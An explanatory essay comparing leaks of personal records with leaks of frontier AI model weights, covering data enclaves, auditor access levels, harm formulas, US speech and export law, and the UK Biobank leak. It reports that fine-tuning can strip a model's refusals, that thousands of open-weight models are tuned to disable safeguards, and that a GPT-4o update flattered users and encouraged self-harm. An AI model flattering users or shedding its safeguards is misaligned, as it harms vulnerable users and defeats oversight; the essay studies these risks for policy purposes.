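# How leaked AI model weights differ from leaked personal records, and which data enclave safeguards still work

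## Secure data enclaves, model weights and why they are compared

A data enclave is a controlled facility or remote computer system where approved researchers can analyse confidential records but cannot take them away. Statistical offices and health databases run enclaves for microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than published totals. Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for the weights of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and hardware. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can test a model only through the access its developer allows.

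An enclave exists to prevent leaks, so whether its design suits model weights depends a good deal on how a leak of weights differs from a leak of records.

### A row with no name in it

Here is one row of microdata, invented, of the kind a health survey might hold:

| Sex | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Household income | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 14 March 1971 | Kirkwall | Veterinary surgeon | £61,400 | Epilepsy |

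The row has no name, address or patient number, but it still identifies one person. Anyone who knows roughly when and where this vet was born can find her row and learn her income and illness. Statisticians call it disclosure when someone learns something confidential about an identifiable person from data or published results.

An intruder can identify the vet without knowing her. *Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) describes how software matches rows across two files that have no ID number in common but share fields such as date and place of birth. The program compares two rows field by field, multiplies each result by the importance of that field, and adds these into a single score. It declares a match above an upper threshold, rejects the pair below a lower one, and sends anything in between to a person for review. If the second file is a staff list with names,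 a match can attach the vet's name to her record.

Two features of government records make this easier. They often cover everyone who used a service, so an intruder can be fairly sure the target is in the file. Another organisation also usually holds an exact copy of part of the data, and may guard it lightly because it doesn't consider the data confidential. Ritchie and Smith note that people who link data for a living complain more about the difficulty of getting good matches than about the danger, since official records are messy and keep changing. Still, they cite matching programs, trained on known pairs, that scored around 0.95 on three of four test sets, on a scale where 1 means no false matches and no missed ones. Deleting names reduces the risk but leaves a good deal of it.

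### One researcher's route through an enclave

The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs an enclave called the Secure Research Service and counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. Suppose an economist wants to use it to find out whether changing schools affects exam results.

The economist first needs personal accreditation. ONS requires either a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. The economist then takes a free course on data security and disclosure, sits a test at the end, and signs a declaration to keep the data confidential. The economist's name normally goes on a public register. Full accreditation lasts five years, after which the holder sits the test again.

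The project needs its own approval. Reviewers check that the study is feasible and ethical, the data owner must agree, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. According to figures ONS published in October 2026, the median application took 50 working days, including the time researchers spent answering queries, and the data took a median of 17 more to arrive.

The most sensitive dataset in the project determines where the economist may work. For some data, ONS requires one of its own safe rooms or a SafePod, a small secure room of the same standard, usually at a university. For other data, it allows the economist to work from the office or home if the employer has signed a security agreement. ONS never allows access from outside the UK. The economist may use a phone only to receive login codes, and ONS monitors the service continuously.

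The economist can work fairly freely on the rows inside the enclave. Results can leave only as "outputs", such as tables, descriptive text or whole papers, and ONS staff check every one as a last safeguard, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) gives an idea of what they look for. A count of fewer than 10 pupils cannot leave unless the researcher shows that it carries no disclosure risk and the data owner agrees. If a table with a withheld count also includes a total, the researcher has to recalculate the total from the remaining cells, because otherwise a reader could work out the missing number by subtraction.

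ONS allows machine learning in the enclave only to produce static outputs such as tables, charts or code, and researchers may not bring model files in or take them out. A person checking outputs can inspect the cells of a table but has no comparable way to inspect a file of model weights.

These stages follow the Five Safes, a framework developed at ONS. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to early 2003, when the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual research centre, along with a scheme that split the problem into projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 ONS had added a fifth heading, data, so that the scheme could also describe files it published openly. A researcher in New Zealand suggested the name in the early 2010s. The table shows the question under each heading and how Green and Ritchie rate the controls on one dataset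 released in two ways.

| Heading | Question | Openly published file | Data enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | None | High: application with human review |
| Safe people | How far can the data holder trust the users? | None | High: compulsory training |
| Safe settings | How much protection does the environment give? | None | High: isolated system |
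| Safe outputs | Could the results breach confidentiality? | None | High: staff review every output |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Very high: full anonymisation | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

Green and Ritchie treat the five headings as controls to be adjusted together, and complain that some organisations read them as separate pass-or-fail tests. With an open file, all the protection comes from altering the data. An enclave can leave the data nearly intact because the other four controls are stricter. Critics have called the framework a box-ticking exercise, and Green and Ritchie concede that a careless organisation can make it one.

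### What weights are, and who wants to see them

A language model's weights are very large tables of numbers. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. The software turns a prompt into lists of numbers and multiplies them through the tables, layer by layer, to produce a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change during inference.

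Fine-tuning does change them. It is further training that alters a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. The software runs the model on new examples, measures the error *L*, and shifts each weight *w* a little in whichever direction reduces that error:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. The same few lines of code can make a model better at Welsh or readier to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse.

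Inference and fine-tuning both require the weights to be on the machine. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of five levels of weight protection defined by the research organisation RAND, lists both, along with training and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), as operations that require direct access to the weights. It confines all four to "weight enclaves", isolated networks where the weights are stored and run. The weights must stay inside the enclave, though requests and answers may cross its boundary.

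Outsiders mostly have no access inside that boundary. Anyone may download an open-weight model and do as they like with it, but outsiders can use a closed model only through a chat window or an API, an interface through which their own programs can send requests. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain that independent testers want more access than this because developers work fast and under commercial pressure, and may have blind spots about their own products. They add that developers hesitate because a tester's access is one more route by which a competitor, a criminal or a state-backed spy might reach the weights.

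People in the field sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, for instance asking for help with a cyberattack and seeing whether the model complies. This can prove that a failure exists but can do little to prove that there are none, because nobody can try every prompt.

Grey-box access also gives a tester a limited view of the model's internals, which might include the probability the model gives to each possible answer to an exam question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that one query then replaces many, because the tester no longer has to estimate those probabilities by repeating the question.

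White-box access lets an auditor inspect all of a model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through a chat window, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from those numbers whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not carrying that information forward, which is much better evidence against pandering than transcripts are.

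Researchers disagree about the borders between the levels. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserve white-box for testers who can also redefine the error that training reduces. For the enclave question, it matters more whether the tester can take a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access when auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The economist has nearly the same kind of access to pupil records.

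### The case for copying the enclave

Records and weights are both expensive to produce and easy to copy, and both are useful to people who don't need to own them, such as an economist studying schools or an auditor examining a model. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies tools from data privacy to AI because of this similarity, and identifies a "copy problem" common to both, in which an owner who hands over the file can no longer enforce rules on its use. An owner who keeps the file and lets others query it can set conditions, and can withdraw access if the model turns out to be harmful.

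Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that a model released for download can spread worldwide and cannot be retracted, but that overly tight access rules could delay safety research when it is most needed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, seek a middle way through "structured access", which gives researchers only as much access as their work requires.

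Some of the proposals closely resemble the ONS rules. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, propose that vetted or accredited researchers use closed models through a secure environment, such as an on-site terminal. They would also have an independent body choose the researchers and projects, because developers now favour research that suits their own priorities. Casper and colleagues would bring auditors on site, and cite the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an opinion piece on the Alignment Forum, proposes the kind of secure rooms that governments use for classified material. It adds that such rooms, with enough computing power, could open frontier models to academics who have no other access. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have run a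 small trial evaluation inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) records that they used the old public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions.

Safe people, projects, settings and outputs all have some counterpart in these schemes, but safe data does not. Weights have no de-identified version, because the abilities that make a model useful are largely the same ones that make it dangerous if misused. Developers train models to suppress harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which those abilities resurfaced after fine-tuning on a small number of new examples.

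### Where the likeness may break

Model weights and personal records are most alike while the enclave keeps them secure. After a leak, the first difference is who gets hurt. Leaked records expose the people they describe, and the office that lost the records can in principle write to all of them. Leaked weights cost the developer its investment and also endanger people whom someone running the model may later target, and nobody can list those people in advance.

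A hostile state might want personal records or model weights for different reasons. Records could help it find and pressure particular people, while weights could give it a capability it would otherwise have to build. How much each is worth to a state, and whether states pursue both, are empirical questions.

Stolen model weights and stolen personal records both appear very hard to recall, because both are files that can be copied. Using the weights at full scale takes serious hardware, while using the records takes only a laptop, and this may affect how far working copies spread. The two may also differ in how long they stay valuable. A person's date of birth never changes, and a diagnosis may matter for the rest of their life. Newer models overtake a stolen one, perhaps within months, although it can still do everything it could on the day of the theft.

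Weights are also a working tool, whereas the vet's row gives a thief only information about the vet. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model to write code and answer technical questions, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. How bad that is depends on marginal uplift, meaning how much the leaked model adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with public tools. The theft may be mainly a commercial loss if good open-weight models are close behind, but otherwise it could endanger people who have no connection to the developer.

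## How leaked records and leaked weights cause harm in theory

Two simple formulas, one for each kind of leak, illustrate where the harm comes from and who suffers it. All numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### Harm from a leaked file of records

For records, the expected harm is a sum over everyone in the file:

*H*(records) = Σ *p*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that someone identifies person *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the harm to that person if it happens. Suppose a thief takes a file on 500,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of being identified. The expected number of identifications is 500,000 × 0.001 = 500, and the expected harm is 500 times the average harm of one identification.

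The chance *p* is hard to estimate. Ritchie and Smith observe that experts tend to discuss whether re-identification is possible and neglect how likely it is, given the skill, time and money it takes. It is certainly possible, and they cite Latanya Sweeney's calculation that date of birth, gender and zip code together single out 87% of Americans. If a search worked for all of those people and failed for everyone else, a *p* of 0.1% would mean that someone looks for about one person in 870. An enclave file keeps nearly all its detail, so once it leaks, *p* depends mostly on how many of the people in it someone looks for.

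An expected total of 500 can also describe very different leaks:

| Who is at risk | Chance | Expected identifications |
|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 people, equally and separately | 0.1% each | 500 |
| 5,000 people with unusual traits, and nobody else | 10% each | 500 |
| Everyone together, if the thief has a register of names to match against | 0.1% that the whole file falls at once | 500 |

A leak that exposes only people with unusual traits is probably worse than the number of people identified suggests, because a trait that makes someone easy to find may also be the one they most want to hide. Suppose being identified causes 1 unit of harm to most people but 100 units to each of 5,000 people with a stigmatised illness. If everyone is equally likely to be identified, about 5 of the 500 people identified have the illness, and the total harm is about 995 units. If all 500 have it, the total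 is 50,000 units. An office that reported only the expected number of identifications would report the same figure in both cases.

The chance can also change after the theft. Ritchie and Smith imagine the UK copying Norway, which puts people's salary and tax details online. Anyone could then probably identify people in Labour Force Survey files that academics already hold, with very little effort and without any new leak.

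The formula also counts a wrong match as zero harm, though an employer who mistakenly links a stranger's diagnosis to a job applicant may reject that applicant. In 2014, according to Ritchie and Smith, the UK's energy department asked data experts and members of the public to re-identify people in a protected dataset of energy records. Nobody succeeded, but several named the wrong person. The department decided against releasing the data because it judged that data that looked identifiable would damage its reputation about as much as data that was identifiable.

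Most of the harm falls on people in the file, and some falls on their relatives. The household income in the Kirkwall vet's row may be partly her partner's, and a row that records an inherited disease can reveal information about the person's brothers and sisters. The harm is still limited, because however many criminals get a copy, they can identify at most 500,000 people from it and draw inferences about those people's families.

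### Harm from leaked weights

For weights, the formula is a product:

*H*(weights) = *A* · *u* · *h* · *T*

*A* is the number of harmful attempts per year by people who hold the stolen model, *u* is the marginal uplift per attempt, *h* is the average harm per success, and *T* is the number of years until public models catch up.

Uplift is the success rate with the stolen model minus the success rate with the best public tools. Suppose 4% of attempts at a type of fraud succeed with the best public tools and 5% succeed with the stolen model, an uplift of 1 percentage point. If 20 holders each make 50 attempts a year, 50 of their 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 40. The leak is responsible for the 10 extra successes a year, since the other 40 would have happened anyway.

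The total is 30 if public models catch up after three years, but only 5 if they catch up after six months. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The formula stops at *T* because a criminal could by then do equally well with a free download.

This formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a tool that makes a crime easier may also attract people who would otherwise not have tried. Suppose the stolen model raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500. At a 5% success rate, 75 succeed, against 40 without the leak, so the leak caused 35 of them. Putting 1,500 attempts into the formula gives only 15. Even a study that measured the uplift per attempt perfectly would miss the other 20.

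The average harm can mislead too. If nine of the ten extra successes cost their victims £10,000 each and the tenth costs £10 million, the average is about £1 million, which is far from any of the individual losses. A single rare disaster could outweigh all the other harms combined, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

The victims here are strangers who may never have used the model or dealt with its developer, and nothing in the file limits their number. With 200 holders instead of 20, the example gives 100 extra successes a year. The harm is limited by factors outside the file, mainly the number of people who want to misuse the model and have hardware that can run it.

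The harm from a single identification or a single success varies widely, so the 500 identifications and 10 extra successes don't show that leaked records are fifty times worse. An identification might lead to an awkward conversation or end a career, and a success might be a stolen credit card number or an attack on a hospital. The formulas are useful for showing which quantities matter. For records, these are the number of people in the file and how much interest anyone has in them. For weights, they are the number of misusers and the model's lead over public tools.

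### Work done for someone who does not understand it

The weights formula has a term for attempts because weights are a tool that takes little skill to use. A thief can ask for a program in ordinary language without understanding programming or the weights. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that even the researchers who study the insides of models largely do not understand how the models work.

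A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make misuse harder by checking who its customers are, filtering requests and answers, and closing accounts. Casper and colleagues, writing about models that anyone may download, explain that the developer loses these controls once users have the weights. Users can easily switch off filters that sit outside the model. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

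The same paper contrasts two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

A thief can do anything with a stolen model that someone who downloads an open model can do, but far fewer people may hold the stolen one. A criminal group or government that went to the trouble of stealing a model has reason to keep it private. If it does, *A* stays small unless the model leaks again.

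### How US law separates code that speaks from code that works

American judges have argued since the 1990s about whether computer code is more like a text or a machine, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. The question now matters for weights too, because Congress could more easily restrict the spread of dangerous weights if sharing them did not count as speech.

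The argument began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a government licence to publish it. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. The ruling has no legal force, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government settled before the rehearing took place. People often shorten the ruling to the slogan "code is speech", and it has still influenced later cases.

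Rozenshtein thinks the slogan claims too much, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, everything would be speech about itself. Rozenshtein applies the point to AI by comparing a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code. The weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them to make a computer do something.

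Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, discuss and teach in graduate courses, but probably not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, and say that the court in Bernstein's case denied object code protection. The court expressly gave no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it to express ideas. Their comparison may still be right, but the case supports it less than they suggest.

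In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights either, since a training process produces them. They accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, but argue that models are tools for expression and so receive weaker protection than expression itself. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise classify spreading weights as conduct.

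Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reverses this argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He holds that the algorithms are the instructions, which governments have more freedom to regulate, while the weights are data that encode an enormous body of human speech. People choose that speech with care, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts will answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis concludes that courts should apply their toughest test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Under this argument, weights can encode speech even though nobody can read them, just as the pits on a CD can.

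The comparison to a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD player recovers the song a musician recorded, whereas a model can answer a new question with a paragraph nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that language models generally don't convey distinct ideas the way a sentence does, but replies that existing law has never required this. That may be correct as law, but it has little bearing on what a thief can do with the weights.

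The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, also opposes limits on access to AI models. It argues that such limits raise the same free-speech concerns as the old limits on encryption software, and would deprive the public of good tools without making anyone safer.

A recent appeals ruling favours those who call weights a tool, although it concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, and New Jersey made it a crime to give them to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Ann Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Courts must look at the context, including who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what information, if any, people get from it. The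 company lost because its complaint contained too few facts for the court to decide.

Krause drew on an older case in which the court contrasted a book about mushrooms with an aeronautical chart. Both contain information, but that court treated the book as pure expression and likened the chart to a compass, a product that a pilot relies on. Weights in ordinary use look much more like the chart. But the test depends on context, so the same file might count as speech in one setting and not in another. Two researchers who exchange a small model to study how it works have a better claim to be communicating than a hacker who passes a stolen one to a fraud ring.

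The law remains unsettled. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and says that appeals courts now disagree. According to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on 25 November, and the Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

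Leaked records may have a better claim to count as speech than leaked weights do. Krause discusses a case about a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call between union leaders. The Supreme Court treated handing over the recording as speech, like handing out a pamphlet, because its purpose was to tell people what the callers had said. A leaked medical record also conveys information, but the claim would often fail because the phone call was about a public issue and a stranger's epilepsy is not. Still, the comparison shows that free-speech protection is a poor guide to danger, since judges ask whether a file communicates something, and a file can do serious harm whether or not it does.

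Export law is more directly useful for designing an enclave, because it separates using a model from possessing it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's prompt is probably not an export, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Giving someone the weights probably is an export, since weights and architecture together are the whole working model. The government could have replied that someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering source code from object code, which is laborious but possible. US rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt object code anyway.

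### "Weights are only numbers"

One objection to contrasting leaked weights with leaked records is that a file of weights, like a file of health records, does nothing until someone loads it into a program. Defense Distributed made a similar claim about its gun files, calling them "mere information stores" that did not run by themselves. Krause did not find that enough to bring the files under the First Amendment.

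Paradis is right that, to a computer scientist, weights are data and the program that runs them is the algorithm. But the weights are the scarce part of the system and were very expensive for the developer to produce, while a thief can often find suitable software for free. The program carries out much the same multiplications whatever numbers it receives, so if the thief replaces a poor model's weights with a good model's, the same software starts giving expert answers.

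Model weights are like the paper roll for a player piano, which is useless without the piano. Someone who has the right kind of piano can put in the roll and hear a sonata without ever having had a lesson. A spreadsheet of 500,000 patients offers no comparable benefit to someone who doesn't know what to look for in it.

The objection does correct one exaggeration, that stolen weights are ready to use. The thief still needs computing power and perhaps software adapted to an unusual architecture. These requirements reduce the number of holders who can make any attempts, so they belong in *A*.

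### Records can be put to work too

A better objection is that criminals and governments also use records to do things. A blackmailer could threaten to tell the vet's employer about her epilepsy, and an intelligence service could search a leaked file for officials in debt. If being used in this way makes something a tool, then records are tools as well.

The objection points to a step that the records formula does not show separately. Identification alone may do little damage, and much of *h*ᵢ depends on whether anyone then acts on it. One could split *h*ᵢ into the chance that someone acts and the damage if they do, which would make the formula more like the one for weights, which includes attempts and successes.

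Leaked records and leaked weights still differ in two ways. A leaked record is useful against the person it describes and perhaps a few people close to them, while a model that writes convincing threats can be used against anybody. The vet's diagnosis, for example, gives a blackmailer no hold over her neighbour. A record also stops being useful for blackmail once the secret is out. If the vet tells her employer about the diagnosis, the blackmailer can no longer threaten to reveal it, whereas a model can write a thousand threatening letters without the later ones being any less convincing.

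The two leaks can also make each other worse. In 2018, Ritchie and Smith took some reassurance from the skill that re-identification requires, suggesting that simple measures, such as swapping some records and rounding values, may confuse all but the most experienced analysts. At the time, an intruder without that skill would have had to find someone who had it. A capable model can now do much of an analyst's work, including reading half a million rows, picking out the people most vulnerable to pressure and drafting a letter to each. That raises *p* for old files as well as new ones. The leak of a frontier model adds only the harm that public models could not have enabled, which may be small for this sort of task.

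### Personal data inside weights

The distinction between weights and records is least clear when a model is trained on confidential records. A model that fits its training examples too closely can retain information about particular people, so anyone who takes it out of the enclave may also take some of the records.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs an enclave for data from long-running population studies. Under a policy last updated in December 2025, researchers may apply to bring a model in, but no model of any type may leave under any circumstances. The stated reason is that participants' data could be embedded in the weights. A team that trains a diagnostic model there therefore cannot test it on outside patients or use it in a clinic. The team may share its code with others in the enclave, who could then retrain the model, but only inside the enclave.

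UK LLC also worries that a modern model, unlike a table of results, may be able to predict a vast range of medical outcomes, including many that the researcher never had permission to study. Its policy therefore allows researchers to develop, train and analyse a model only for the project described in their application, and staff audit projects to check that they comply.

The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), which also runs an enclave for health data, is more permissive. Its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* allows a trained model to leave the enclave if it passes a set of checks. A TRE, or trusted research environment, is another name for a data enclave. HIC staff look at the type of model and how the researchers trained it, then run attacks against it.

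One of these attacks is membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It works because most models are more confident about examples they were trained on. Suppose a model trained on epilepsy patients is 97% confident when a tester enters the vet's details, but only about 70% confident for similar people who were not in the training data. (These figures are also invented.) The tester can guess that her record was in the training data. Since everyone in that data had epilepsy, the guess discloses her diagnosis even though the model never output any records.

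HIC acknowledges that this changes the check. Staff look for definite evidence of individual records in an ordinary table, but they can only estimate the risk that a model contains such records, and they reserve the right to refuse release. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one later. UK LLC avoids the problem by not releasing models at all. Its policy is based on the possibility that weights contain personal data, and gives no estimate of how often they do or how much they contain. Ritchie and Smith criticised re-identification experts for the same habit, but it is easier to defend here because the enclave could not be sure of getting a released model back.

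A leaked model can therefore cause both kinds of harm. If its weights hold traces of patients' data, the records formula applies to those patients, and *p* becomes the chance that someone extracts or infers their data. If the model is also a capable general tool, the weights formula applies too, and the two harms add up. For a small model that predicts seizures, nearly all the harm would probably be to patients. A frontier model fine-tuned on hospital records could cause both kinds of harm.

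The health enclaves designed their rules to protect patients, so not all of the rules would work for frontier models. UK LLC's ban would keep a frontier model inside for as long as the enclave stayed secure, whatever the reason for the ban. HIC's tests would not give the same protection, because a model that retained nothing about any patient could pass every membership inference test and still be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

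## Recorded leaks and what happened to the copies

Owners of leaked files have repeatedly persuaded websites to delete adverts, links and downloads. But no owner in the cases below, whether of health records or model weights, has shown that it recovered or destroyed every copy.

The most detailed account concerns UK Biobank, a charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers and shares it with approved researchers around the world.

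### Half a million health records on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace for private sellers owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) published its investigation in June. Its staff had looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and one of these described records on all 500,000, including coded diagnoses.

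Staff posed as a buyer for that listing and used the screenshots they received to trace the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. Tongji Hospital, the source of another listing, gave a similar account involving a temporary employee. UK Biobank has no clear explanation for the remaining listing. Volunteers' code numbers in a screenshot matched a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital, but the dataset matched one at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

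Early statements identified three accredited institutions as the source. But in the two cases with a clear explanation, the person who took the data was not accredited to use it. Background checks on registered researchers do little to prevent this if a colleague can borrow their password.

The data leaked through a gap in the platform's controls. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download most of its data if they agreed to delete it when their project ended. In August 2024 it moved nearly all researchers to an online platform and marked every file it supplied there as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked the files they exported. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it, as they could with any results file.

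UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, and under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications. That review can catch a careless table in a journal article, but it happens long after a file has left the enclave. ONS staff check every output before release, so the same trick would have had to get past a person. The UK Biobank case is evidence about an enclave with one of its five controls largely missing, and it would be unfair to judge enclaves in general by it.

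### Removing a listing and recalling a copy

UK Biobank asked the British government for help on 20 April and sent a minister the web addresses of the listings, which were gone by the next morning. When new listings appeared, Alibaba removed them too and set up an automatic search for more. Ian Murray, the minister who announced the leak to Parliament on 23 April, thanked the Chinese government for its speed. He also said that Alibaba and the British embassy in Beijing were still playing "whack-a-mole" with anything else that came up, according to Hallam (2026), in *UK*, an article for Deutsche Welle.

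Xianyu held only the adverts, and sellers delivered the data by other means. Some of these listings mentioned Quark, Alibaba's online storage service. Deleting an advert makes the seller harder for new buyers to find but leaves the file on the seller's computer.

Murray told Parliament that nobody was thought to have bought the data, and UK Biobank repeated this in its investigation. That may well be true of payments through Xianyu, but UK Biobank also describes people getting data from sellers. The project leader at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital contacted a seller and examined a dataset, which UK Biobank's analysts then identified. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public statistics, and one appeared to be real records of volunteers. UK Biobank dates this to after Murray's statement, when Alibaba had already removed the original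 listings. If that order is right, at least one seller could still supply the data after its listing was removed.

UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to deal with the copies. The Second Xiangya Hospital's project team said it had required the postgraduate to delete everything. Tongji Hospital said it had inspected every storage device the temporary employee used and found no other UK Biobank data. Both accounts may be true, but UK Biobank acknowledges that it cannot independently verify them. Inspecting known devices also cannot reveal copies on undisclosed devices or copies that other people have already downloaded.

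UK Biobank said the incident "has been contained rapidly". That fairly describes the adverts, but it seems too generous for the data, because nobody knows how many copies exist.

### Older copies on researchers' computers

The people behind the listings were among many who had copies. By UK Biobank's count, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it after their agreements ended. Around 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data in April 2026.

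Researchers had already made some of this data public by accident. Journals encourage researchers to publish the code behind their results, usually on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and researchers sometimes uploaded volunteers' records along with the code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one such dataset, with millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. The Guardian revealed the exposures in March 2026, a month before the Xianyu listings.

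UK Biobank responded with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, by a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl, counts 110 notices against 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. Copyright notices are an unusual way to protect patients, but large American websites respond to them. Each notice covers only the copy at the address it names. In its investigation, UK Biobank accepts that other people may have copied data from a public repository without its knowledge, and mentions similar exposures on the Chinese site Gitee and on Software Heritage, which archives public code. In *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complained that some of the records were still online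 months after UK Biobank first heard about them.

UK Biobank now scans for misplaced data every day, and has suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless. Murray said in Parliament that Yale had lost its accreditation over a data breach.

UK Biobank's best way to get old copies deleted is to control future access. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message from the charity's chief executive to researchers, makes access to the reopened platform conditional on confirming that data from finished projects has been deleted. A university that wants to keep using UK Biobank therefore has a strong reason to search its old drives. A group that finished its research in 2019 and moved on has much less reason to do so, and the condition gives someone who stole the data no reason to delete it.

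### The harm and the half-year closure

UK Biobank knows of no volunteer being identified without their cooperation in 14 years, which it expresses as a rate below 1 in 500,000. This rate includes only known cases. Someone who lost a job offer because of a diagnosis might never learn where the employer found it, so the rate is a poor estimate of the chance *p* in the records formula.

UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth and rare occupations, which are better reasons to think *p* is fairly low. The invented vet from Kirkwall would be harder to find in its files than in the row shown earlier. But Murray said the data could still include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and mental health, and that the charity could not guarantee nobody would be identifiable. The oversight committee behind the investigation thinks existing research on re-identification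 lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and wants a new study that accounts for the latest AI models.

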